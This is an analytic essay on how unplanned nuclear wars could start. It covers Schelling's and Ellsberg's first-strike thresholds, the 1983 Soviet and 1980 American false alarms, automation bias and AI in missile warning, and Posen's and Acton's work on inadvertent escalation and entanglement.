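# Accidental and inadvertent war, and the risk of escalation driven by AI

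## How a war that nobody planned can start

A war can start, or grow far beyond what anyone wanted, without any government planning it. A radar may show an attack that is not happening, a crew may fire without orders, or a government may take a step it thinks harmless but its rival treats as the start of a war. American strategists began to study the problem seriously in the late 1950s, when long-range bombers and missiles were cutting the time between warning and nuclear attack to minutes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed concern about it. All nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI researchers Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warned in June 2025 that even AI outside nuclear weapon systems may shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis.

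Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state intentionally raises the level of a conflict. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that its act will escalate the conflict, probably by crossing one of the other side's thresholds. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, or from a technical failure. For example, a navy that sinks a warship to widen a war escalates deliberately. If it sinks the ship without realising that the rival will treat the loss as a reason for all-out war, the escalation is inadvertent. If a crew fires on the wrong ship, the escalation is accidental.

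The economist Thomas Schelling used the broader term "accidental war" for a war that someone decides to start because an accident, a false alarm or a misunderstanding has made waiting look too dangerous. Such a war can belong to more than one of the three kinds, since the trigger may be an accident while the attack is a choice. Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss preemption, striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike, under deliberate escalation, which is a fair description of the last step. Strategic stability, the condition that is supposed to prevent such a war, usually means that no nuclear-armed state has anything to gain by striking first, even in a crisis. But James Acton, quoted in the essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, has observed that the term's proponents never settled on a single definition.

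### Accidents and decisions

In 1960 most of the detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start were in novels. In one of them, *Red Alert*, an American general tries to trap his country into attacking the Soviet Union. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, admired the novel because it traced every step from the general's mischief to the brink of war. Most people could imagine an accident, such as a meteor that looks like a missile on a radar screen or a bomb that falls out of an aircraft, but they left out how it would lead to war. Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a screen destroys nothing until somebody concludes that it is a missile and that there is no time to check. Preventing accidents is therefore at most half the remedy, and the other half is to constrain the decisions that follow them.

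This makes accidental war a problem of deterrence, and a harder one than usual. A calm government will hold back if a war it starts looks worse than peace. A frightened government instead compares starting a war now with the worse war it may suffer if it waits. Threatening it can backfire, because although the prospect of retaliation discourages it from attacking, the harm it expects if its rival attacks first gives it a reason to act sooner.

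Schelling thought that a frightened government would wait for better evidence unless it gained by striking first. If striking an hour before the enemy brings no advantage and striking an hour after brings no penalty, a false alarm causes an hour of fear but not a war. The idea of accidental war rests on the premise that striking first brings a large advantage and that each side knows the other knows this.

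A force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Schelling's example was the proposal to keep some American nuclear bombers in the air at all times. He granted, for the sake of argument, that this would cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground. But an attack on their bases would not destroy bombers already in the air, so a president with an ambiguous warning would have less reason to rush. Soviet leaders could also relax a little, because their main reason to expect an American attack was American fear of a Soviet one. Critics replied that bombers in the air might themselves set off Soviet false alarms. Schelling gave no way to tell whether that danger would outweigh the calming effect he described.

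He saw the same trade-off in how a country protects its ability to retaliate. It can buy early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and people that detect and report a missile attack, and launch before the enemy's warheads land. Or it can buy a second-strike force, meaning weapons in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile launchers that can survive an attack and then retaliate. The two compete for the same money, and each can partly substitute for the other. A commander whose force can survive an attack can wait, but one whose force must launch within fifteen minutes has to choose, whenever the alarm goes off, between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of the force.

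### The threshold for striking first

A hypothetical calculation shows when fear of an attack can lead a side to strike first. Suppose a side loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. Let *p* be the probability, as the side believes it to be, that the rival is about to attack. If the side waits, it loses *pb* on average. To minimize its expected loss, the side will strike when *pb* is greater than *a*, that is, when *p* exceeds *a/b*.

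When both sides' forces are vulnerable, the first strike destroys most of what the other side could have fired back, so striking first is far better than waiting to be struck. If *a* = 40 and *b* = 100, for example, the threshold is 0.4, and a government could attack even if it thinks the other side probably won't. When both sides' forces are secure, the attacker suffers nearly as much as the victim. If *a* = 90 and *b* = 95, the threshold rises to about 0.95, so a government would attack only if it were nearly certain that an attack was coming. A false alarm, such as a flock of birds on a radar screen, is unlikely to make it that certain.

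Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, worked out the same threshold in general form and called it the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) allows the value of peace to differ from zero. If a government expects to lose 20 even without a nuclear war, because it is losing a smaller war or its allies are deserting it, the threshold in the vulnerable case falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the government needs less evidence to reach it.

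Ellsberg applied the idea to a proposal to base American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. These missiles would do little to strengthen deterrence, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, leaving few for retaliation. But they would do great damage in an American first strike. Moscow's loss from waiting (*b*) would therefore rise sharply while its loss from striking (*a*) hardly changed, and the threshold would drop. The missiles would also make a first strike more attractive to Washington. Moscow would notice this, so its *p* might rise towards the lower threshold. Submarines and mobile missiles have the opposite effect.

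### How fear feeds on itself

So far each side's *p* has been a given, but in practice it depends on what the rival thinks, including what the rival thinks about *p*. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared the situation to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asked whether it could lead two rational players into war.

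His first attempt suggested that they could not. He gave each side 1 point for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, minus 0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked. He then added a chance, known to both sides, that each would attack against its own interest, through madness or by mistake. With that chance at 0.2 for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The dividing line is 0.5, and fear does not build on itself on either side of it. If both players can see that the basic risk is too small to justify attacking, neither has reason to expect the other to attack out of fear.

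According to the historian Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), this disappointed Schelling, who dropped the game and built a second model with tools from the macroeconomics he had learned as a student. The second model is about warning systems, which can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. With a given system, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. A government that grows more afraid will require less evidence before it treats a signal as an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the danger rise and lowers its own standard of evidence, which gives the first government more reason to be afraid, even though neither has decided to go to war.

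Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. An outside shock that adds 3 points to one side's chance then ends up raising that chance by 4 points in total and the other side's by 2. If each side instead reacts by nine tenths of a point, the same shock grows to about 16 points on one side and 14 on the other. Schelling's condition for a stable balance was that the product of the two reactions stay below 1, because once it reaches 1 there is no level at which the two chances settle.

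Suppose each side starts out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will attack, and both are jumpy, with reactions of nine tenths. The 3-point shock, perhaps a collision between two warships, raises both beliefs to around 45 per cent. That is above the 40 per cent threshold for vulnerable forces, so both sides would have a reason to strike, but far below the 95 per cent threshold for secure forces. Ellsberg suspected as much when he remarked that the reciprocal fear matters most where both sides' critical risks are low.

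By October 1957, according to Wilson, the commander of the American bomber force was putting up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. Bombers that took off on a warning were to fly to a set point and continue only if they received a further order. This guarded against an American mistake but not a Soviet one. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that American bombers might take off because of meteors or birds on a radar screen, Soviet bombers might take off in response, and the two fleets might sight each other over the Arctic and each conclude that the attack was real. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, raised much the same objection in private that month.

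### Misperception and reassurance

Governments also misjudge how they look to their rivals. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argued that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume their rivals know it too, and so don't expect their defensive measures to frighten anyone. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed China understood it was in no danger. When China intervened, American leaders could explain it only by China's unremitting hostility. Defensive measures can also pose a real threat, because of what Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls the security dilemma: many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, since a bomber that can retaliate can usually also attack. Each side arms, interprets the other's response as aggression and arms again. If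 this spiral convinces a government that war is coming, it chooses between attacking first and waiting to be attacked, no longer between war and peace. Jervis thought some spirals arise from real conflicts of interest rather than misunderstanding. The United States and Japan grew more hostile through the 1930s because their aims in China were incompatible, and a state that reassures a true aggressor may invite the attack it fears.

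If fear of attack can start a war, then rivals have a shared interest in calming each other, and Schelling thought they should prepare the means beforehand. After an accident, one government might tell the other what had happened, ask it not to act, and assure it that its own side had not mistaken the event for an attack. Observers might confirm that no strike was in preparation, though they might also learn where the host's weapons were. Two forces on full alert deter each other, but whichever relaxes first is vulnerable for a time, and the longer both stay on alert, the more chances there are for a mistake. Schelling therefore wanted an agreed schedule for "synchronized relaxation". He was less hopeful about a pact to demand more evidence before firing, because neither side can observe the standard that the other will apply in an emergency.

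Disarmament is of limited help in preventing accidental war. Having fewer weapons should reduce accidents, but a force so small that a surprise attack could destroy it makes its owner nervous and gives the rival reason to be nervous too.

### Does the theory fit the history?

A serious objection is that wars do not seem to start this way. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. Schelling's generation relied on an account of July 1914 in which mobilisation timetables forced Europe into a war that no government wanted. Most historians now think the war resulted from a deliberate political process. Jervis partly agrees, since he thinks Germany would probably have gone to war in 1914 even if it had judged its enemies' intentions correctly.

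The objection counts against the claim that accidents commonly cause wars. It does less damage to the claim that an accident could cause one if leaders were already afraid and striking first gave an advantage, because no government before the nuclear age had to decide within minutes whether to use its weapons or risk losing them. The history does show how much politics matters to that decision. Political hostility affects how afraid a government already is when an accident happens, and what the government expects from peace affects how much fear would make it attack. In a calm year, a false alarm would have to add much more fear to start a war. Even in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Jervis notes, President Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than 50 per cent, and he seems to have meant any armed conflict rather than nuclear war specifically.

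In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling also explained how a state can deliberately create a shared risk that events will get out of control and lead to war, so that its rival backs down first. He recommended something similar to Kennedy in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Governments therefore create some of the fear that makes accidents dangerous.

Since then, most of the attention has gone to three routes to an unplanned war. A warning system can report an attack that is not happening, as the Soviet one did in 1983. An army fighting a conventional war can unintentionally endanger its rival's nuclear forces, a risk that the political scientist Barry Posen analysed. And automated systems on two sides can react to each other faster than people can intervene, a danger that the defence analyst Paul Scharre named "flash war".

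## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and AI in missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers ran the country's early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night. The military had accepted the satellite system, called Oko, for service only nine months earlier. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders 15 minutes at most to respond. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Oko was built to detect the hot exhaust of missiles as they took off, which its designers hoped would extend the warning to about 30 minutes. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion.

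A computer analyzed the satellite data to detect launches, and the system's designers were proud that a person didn't do this. That night it reported one missile rising from the United States, then four more, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators could also look at the satellite's image, and they saw no missile in it. Within minutes Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

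*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) uses Petrov's own account to give his reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely even in a tense year, that the Americans would not start one with five missiles, and that false alarms were known to happen, especially with a system this new. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reprinted his remark to a reporter that he also had "a funny feeling in my gut".

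Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on watch was about 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana could line up. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Montana then reflected sunlight towards the satellite from above most of the air that would normally have dimmed it, though the clouds are a guess. A Soviet commission also blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a second angle.

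### Did Petrov prevent a war?

The alarm went up the chain of command without Petrov, and several layers of command stood between his bunker and a launch. The popular story that he saved the world by refusing to pass it on is therefore misleading. The satellite centre reported to the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. If the General Staff believed an alarm, its duty officer would set up a call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Together they could send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command opened the channels that would let one through, but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions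 on Soviet soil, before the leaders could order a launch.

Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, because the leadership would at most have responded to the alarm by sending the preliminary command. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning (firing before any warhead has landed) in the late 1960s but rejected it, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos and the radars gave too little time for a decision. According to one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. As Schelling had argued, a government whose forces can survive an attack can wait before responding.

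Bruce Blair, who served in the American nuclear command in the early 1970s and later became one of its best-known critics, disagreed. In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) wrote that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. He cited no evidence, whereas Podvig describes the procedure step by step. But Podvig relies largely on memoirs and interviews, since hardly any documents have come to light, and he grants that the system could technically have supported launch on warning. Other alarms support Podvig's account. In January 1978, without telling his superiors, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to show a visiting party official how the system worked. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed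 impact, and nobody had begun the procedure for retaliation.

Some Russian writers are harsher about Petrov. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) argues that his job was to report alarms, not to judge them, and that his story changed from one interview to the next. The article is polemical and relies heavily on one retired general, but its point about who could order a launch fits what is known of the chain of command. Petrov probably did not prevent a war by himself, but he gave nervous superiors a correct assessment early on, without knowing what they would do with the alarm.

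People who write about AI safety tend to tell the popular version. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Petrov, edited by Pablo and Leo, describes him as defying military protocol and cites the 2018 award of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. These writers use him to argue for keeping people in charge of automated systems. Their argument holds even if the historians' doubts are correct, but it leaves out one of the two protections the Soviet Union had in 1983. It had an officer with good reasons to doubt the computer, and a procedure that did not require anyone to act on the alarm. Automating Petrov's job would remove only the officer.

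### Why safeguards fail in organisations

The American warning system also produced false alarms. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test got into the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Ten fighters took off. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. Three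 days later, as engineers tried to reproduce the fault, the false warning reappeared and the crews started their engines again.

Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated, thought the people in the system had done their job (*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Officers could see data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack, and the number of missiles displayed differed between command posts. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is more critical. On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave the all-clear within three minutes of the first reading, but the bomber force took another half-hour to end its alert. Twenty-four minutes in, when everyone had supposedly decided that the data were wrong, the Pentagon's duty officer called a more serious conference, and an airborne command post took off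 in the Pacific. Podvig could find no reasonable explanation for this. The officers' checklists did not cover a display that made no sense.

The political scientist Scott Sagan attributes such episodes to the way organisations work. Purcell's review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan's 1993 book on American nuclear accidents, contrasts two theories. High-reliability theory holds that good training, backups and a strong safety culture can make a hazardous organisation nearly free of accidents. Normal-accident theory, which Sagan favours, holds that in a complex system whose parts depend tightly on each other, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw. In *On the Brink*, a later book review, Sagan argues that each extra safeguard adds complexity and makes the operators overconfident. In August 2007, for example, an American crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country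 without knowing it, because everyone assumed somebody else had checked.

Sagan also thinks that organisations learn badly from accidents because they prefer to blame a cheap part or a junior person rather than the design. This is only partly fair to NORAD, whose officials dwelt on the chip but also admitted that the message was badly designed, and changed it so that the routine test no longer looked like an attack report.

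Blair put more weight on the organisation's purpose. American planners assigned critical Soviet targets to land-based missiles that would survive only if they were launched before Soviet warheads arrived. A president who waited for proof would therefore be unable to carry out much of the war plan, and every procedure pushed him towards a quick launch. Blair called this "going to war by checklist", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007). He also thought that safeguards already inadequate in peacetime would get worse in a crisis. Sagan's theory better explains why false alarms keep happening, while Blair's better explains why a government might act on one.

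### How far to believe an alarm

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends partly on *p*, the probability of an attack as judged before the alarm went off. If the system detects a real attack with probability *d* and raises a false alarm with probability *f* when there is none, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that in peacetime the chance of an attack on any given day, *p*, is one in a million. Over a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. If a crisis raised *p* to one in 1,000, the same system would raise 990,000 real alarms over a billion days and still only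 about 100,000 false ones, so about 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. Petrov was estimating *p* when he reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely.

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. An equally good second sensor would confirm about 980 of the 990 real peacetime alarms and about ten of the 100,000 false ones, so an alarm from both would be real about 99 per cent of the time. This is why the American system combines satellites that detect heat with radars that track objects, since whatever causes an error in one is unlikely to cause an error in the other.

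But suppose that a single AI model interprets the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake with each. If every false alarm from the first sensor also appears on the second, the share of confirmed alarms that are real stays at about 1 per cent. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred appears on both, there will be about 1,000 confirmed false alarms against 980 real ones, and the share falls from 99 per cent to just under half. An officer who sees the two sensors agree may have no way of knowing which case applies.

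Real systems have produced false alarms much more often than the imaginary one. Hart and Goldwater counted three in the eighteen months to June 1980 that were serious enough for American officers to bring senior leaders into the assessment. If that rate had held during the crisis in the example, only about 15 per cent of alarms would have been real.

Fabricated news and images can also raise a government's estimate of *p*, even when its warning systems are working correctly. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread online, and American share prices dipped briefly before officials said there had been no explosion. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May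 2025, several Indian news outlets repeated a doctored video of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. There is no public evidence that any of these fakes changed the readiness of a nuclear force. The greater danger is probably a fake that arrives shortly before a sensor error, because leaders who already think fighting has started are more likely to believe a false warning.

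### What AI could improve and what it could worsen

A warning satellite must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also picks up many other sources of heat. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980 to deal with such detections and with changes to the sensors. A well-trained model might automatically reject more of these other heat sources, including sunlight on clouds, and so reduce false tracks. It might also detect faults in sensors or communication lines. On 3 June 1980, for example, the missile counts jumped about at random, a pattern a machine could flag at once. AI is not always needed to catch such faults. NORAD's repairs included ordinary error-checking codes and a screen that showed staff what they were sending to everyone else. Horowitz adds that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think, and that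 tired or badly trained people make mistakes too.

The main technical problem is the training data. There is no dataset of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a model on simulated ones, and it would learn their assumptions about what an attack looks like. Oko's designers had not allowed for the sun, the clouds and the satellite lining up. A model trained on their assumptions might have made the same mistake, or missed a real attack that did not resemble the simulations. A rival or a third party could also hack a model or feed it signals designed to fool it.

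Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for its errors. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also notes that misplaced confidence in the Patriot air-defence system's ability to distinguish friend from foe led American forces to fire on their own side in 2003.

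Petrov was less exposed to this bias because he had little faith in Oko. Podvig lists the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems among the reasons false alarms did not become dangerous. AI could therefore make false alarms rarer but each one more convincing. If it cut the false-alarm rate in the example a hundredfold, about half of all peacetime alarms would be real instead of 1 per cent. Officers would be right to take alarms more seriously, but would find it harder to spot the false ones. The total risk might still fall because there would be far fewer false alarms, but that depends on how much time officers have and what else they can check.

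Horowitz argues that the danger changes as people get used to a technology. Automation bias does the most harm at first, when they trust it more than it deserves. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it has improved. His example is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. In missile warning, officers at this second stage might ignore a model that had correctly identified an alarm as false. With enough experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Horowitz also expects governments that are confident of their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, and more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

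Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. The last stage looks especially hard to reach in missile warning, because operators can learn from experience how often a system raises false alarms, but not how well it detects a nuclear attack unless one happens. He suggests that a little too much distrust might be useful as a hedge against automation bias.

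### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed the following month, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that humans act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made such a commitment in some form: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea had not.

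Most of these promises concern the decision itself, but Jensen and colleagues point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the agreement with Xi by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. That human may still be unable to tell whether the information is right.

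Human control over a nuclear launch is a much weaker safeguard when the president's advisers have nothing independent to check. Suppose an AI model's output shows 200 incoming missiles, confirmed by satellite and radar, and the president has ten minutes to respond. An officer calls NORAD to ask whether the attack is real, but the staff there are looking at the same output and cannot say how the model reached its conclusion. The president decides to launch in response to missiles that do not exist. The decision is entirely human, and it may even be reasonable given what the president has been told. In 1983, by contrast, Petrov could compare the computer's warning with the satellite's picture, and in 1980 American officers could compare NORAD's numbers with the sensor data.

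## Conventional attacks that endanger nuclear forces, and AI that helps find them

In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an attack that was not happening. In a conventional war, a government might correctly detect an attack on its nuclear forces but misunderstand the reason for it. Its enemy might be sinking submarines to protect a convoy, or bombing radars to let its own aircraft through. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen argued that ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air could create pressure to escalate to nuclear war, without an accident and without anyone preferring a nuclear war.

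### NATO's plans in the far north

One of Posen's cases, which he first described in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), was a war between NATO and the Soviet Union on NATO's northern flank. The Soviet Union based much of its navy on the Kola Peninsula, close to Norway. It planned to keep its missile submarines, which were part of its second-strike force, in the nearby Barents Sea, guarded by other forces. Under the US Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s, aircraft carriers would sail north to strike the Kola bases while attack submarines entered the Barents Sea to hunt the missile submarines.

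The navy had conventional reasons for this. Soviet attack submarines that had to stay home to guard the missile submarines could not go into the Atlantic to sink ships bringing supplies to Europe. Supporters also hoped the threat would deter a Soviet invasion. But NATO's overall strategy was to keep the war conventional for as long as possible. In an interview with Dmitry Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen said that attacking the missile submarines turned the conventional phase into "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. He feared that Moscow might use nuclear weapons to warn the Americans off.

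Suppose a country has 20 missile submarines and thinks it needs at least eight to retaliate. If its enemy sinks two a week, it will have eight left after six weeks. The enemy's admiral may see only a successful campaign against submarines, but the country's leaders can predict in the second week when they will reach the minimum, and they don't know whether the enemy intends to stop before then.

An air war could also endanger Soviet nuclear forces, as the naval war endangered Soviet submarines, by weakening Soviet warning of an attack. NATO aircraft would first have to destroy or jam radars and anti-aircraft missiles, a campaign for which Posen built a numerical model. Any gap in the air defences that let conventional bombers through would also let nuclear bombers through, and without its radars, the Soviet government couldn't see which were coming.

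Commanders can easily miss this because they judge a target by how much its loss would help them win. Civilian leaders might notice, but Posen told Filipoff that they seldom looked at the operational plans. He also expected the navy to press to rush into the Barents Sea during a crisis, before any fighting, because Soviet missile submarines were easier to follow as they left port. He would have relied instead on NATO's anti-submarine barriers between the Kola bases and the Atlantic, and held the attack submarines in reserve. He thought the mere possibility of an American attack would have kept the best Soviet submarines at home.

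Nobody knows how Moscow would have reacted. Posen believes Soviet leaders knew the US Navy's plans, so the campaign might not have surprised them. But a government that expects to lose its second-strike force may still find the loss intolerable. In *Pathways to Disaster*, Van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs (2023) apply similar reasoning to the war in Ukraine. As Russia's conventional capabilities and command systems deteriorate, Moscow may find it harder to tell whether NATO's intentions are defensive.

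### Entanglement

An admiral who sank a Soviet missile submarine at least knew it carried nuclear weapons. The problem is harder when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors, vehicles or communications, so that an attack on one endangers the other. This is called entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) concentrates on the systems that command forces and warn of attack. The United States, Russia and China all have conventional war plans that include strikes on such systems. Acton calls a strike "incidental" if it is meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also damages nuclear command.

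New weapons can entangle conventional and nuclear systems that used to be separate. If the United States deployed long-range conventional glide missiles, Russia's early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. In a conventional war, the United States would then have a reason to attack satellites that Russia also needs to detect a nuclear strike. American systems are vulnerable too. According to War on the Rocks, once older systems retire, the United States will rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a few ground stations and aircraft as backup.

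Acton's 2018 article, which the Carnegie Endowment (2018) summarises, describes three ways in which such a strike could lead to escalation. The first is the familiar fear of losing one's nuclear forces. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim takes a conventional strike on its warning system as preparation for a nuclear attack. The third is the "damage-limitation window". A state that plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by shooting down missiles or destroying them before launch may feel that it has to act while it still can if it is losing the sensors it needs. Spying can also lead to escalation, because a victim that finds an intruder in its warning network may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to read data or to disable the system.

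### Would a threatened state use its weapons?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that the danger is exaggerated. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders who may lose their nuclear weapons almost always have better options than starting a nuclear war against a stronger opponent. Such leaders could, for instance, hide their remaining weapons or ask for a ceasefire. Kroenig and Massa also examine the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the India-Pakistan rivalry, and find no case in which attacking or using entangled forces led to nuclear escalation.

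The first point is a good argument against the idea that a threatened state would launch everything it had. But Posen also considered smaller steps, such as a single demonstration nuclear explosion, and a leader might hope that this would stop the attacks without starting an all-out war. Also, two of Acton's three mechanisms don't depend on the victim fearing for its own weapons. The historical cases are weak tests because the superpowers never fought each other directly and Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991.

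The war in Ukraine provides a better test. SIPRI's researchers report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which supports Kroenig and Massa's argument. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and most of Russia's nuclear force was never in danger. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine does put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons.

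Kroenig and Massa also suggest that entanglement may deter attacks, because an enemy may decide that striking a dual-use system is too risky. This is hard to reconcile with their advice that the United States can target such systems without undue fear of nuclear escalation. If the risk is low enough for the United States to ignore, it probably would not deter other countries either.

### How AI could help find nuclear forces

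Mobile launchers and missile submarines survive by hiding, so an attacker has to search large areas and decide which of many faint signals matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz describes how AI might help. Drones could watch roads for long periods, and algorithms could combine their pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research has run Task Force Ocean, a project to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can.

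A mobile launcher can move between the time an attacker finds it and the time a weapon arrives. If it can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 310 square kilometres. If the weapon takes half an hour, the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain limit where the launcher can go, but the attacker still needs to track it and send its new position to the weapon. The attacker must do this for every launcher at about the same time, across a large country whose army is trying to deceive it.

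Submarines are even harder to find. Horowitz notes that underwater drones have to be small, quiet and long-lasting, and that they cannot easily send data from under the sea. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to go through known passages, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. He grants that faster progress than most experts assumed would make the danger greater. But better software alone would not solve the battery and communication problems.

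The size of the force matters too. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. It then has a 12 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 20. If the force has 200 launchers, an average of 20 will survive, and the chance of destroying them all is less than one in a billion. If AI raises the attacker's success rate to 99 per cent, its chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82 per cent and its chance of destroying all 200 to 13 per cent. SIPRI's researchers similarly conclude that large and varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

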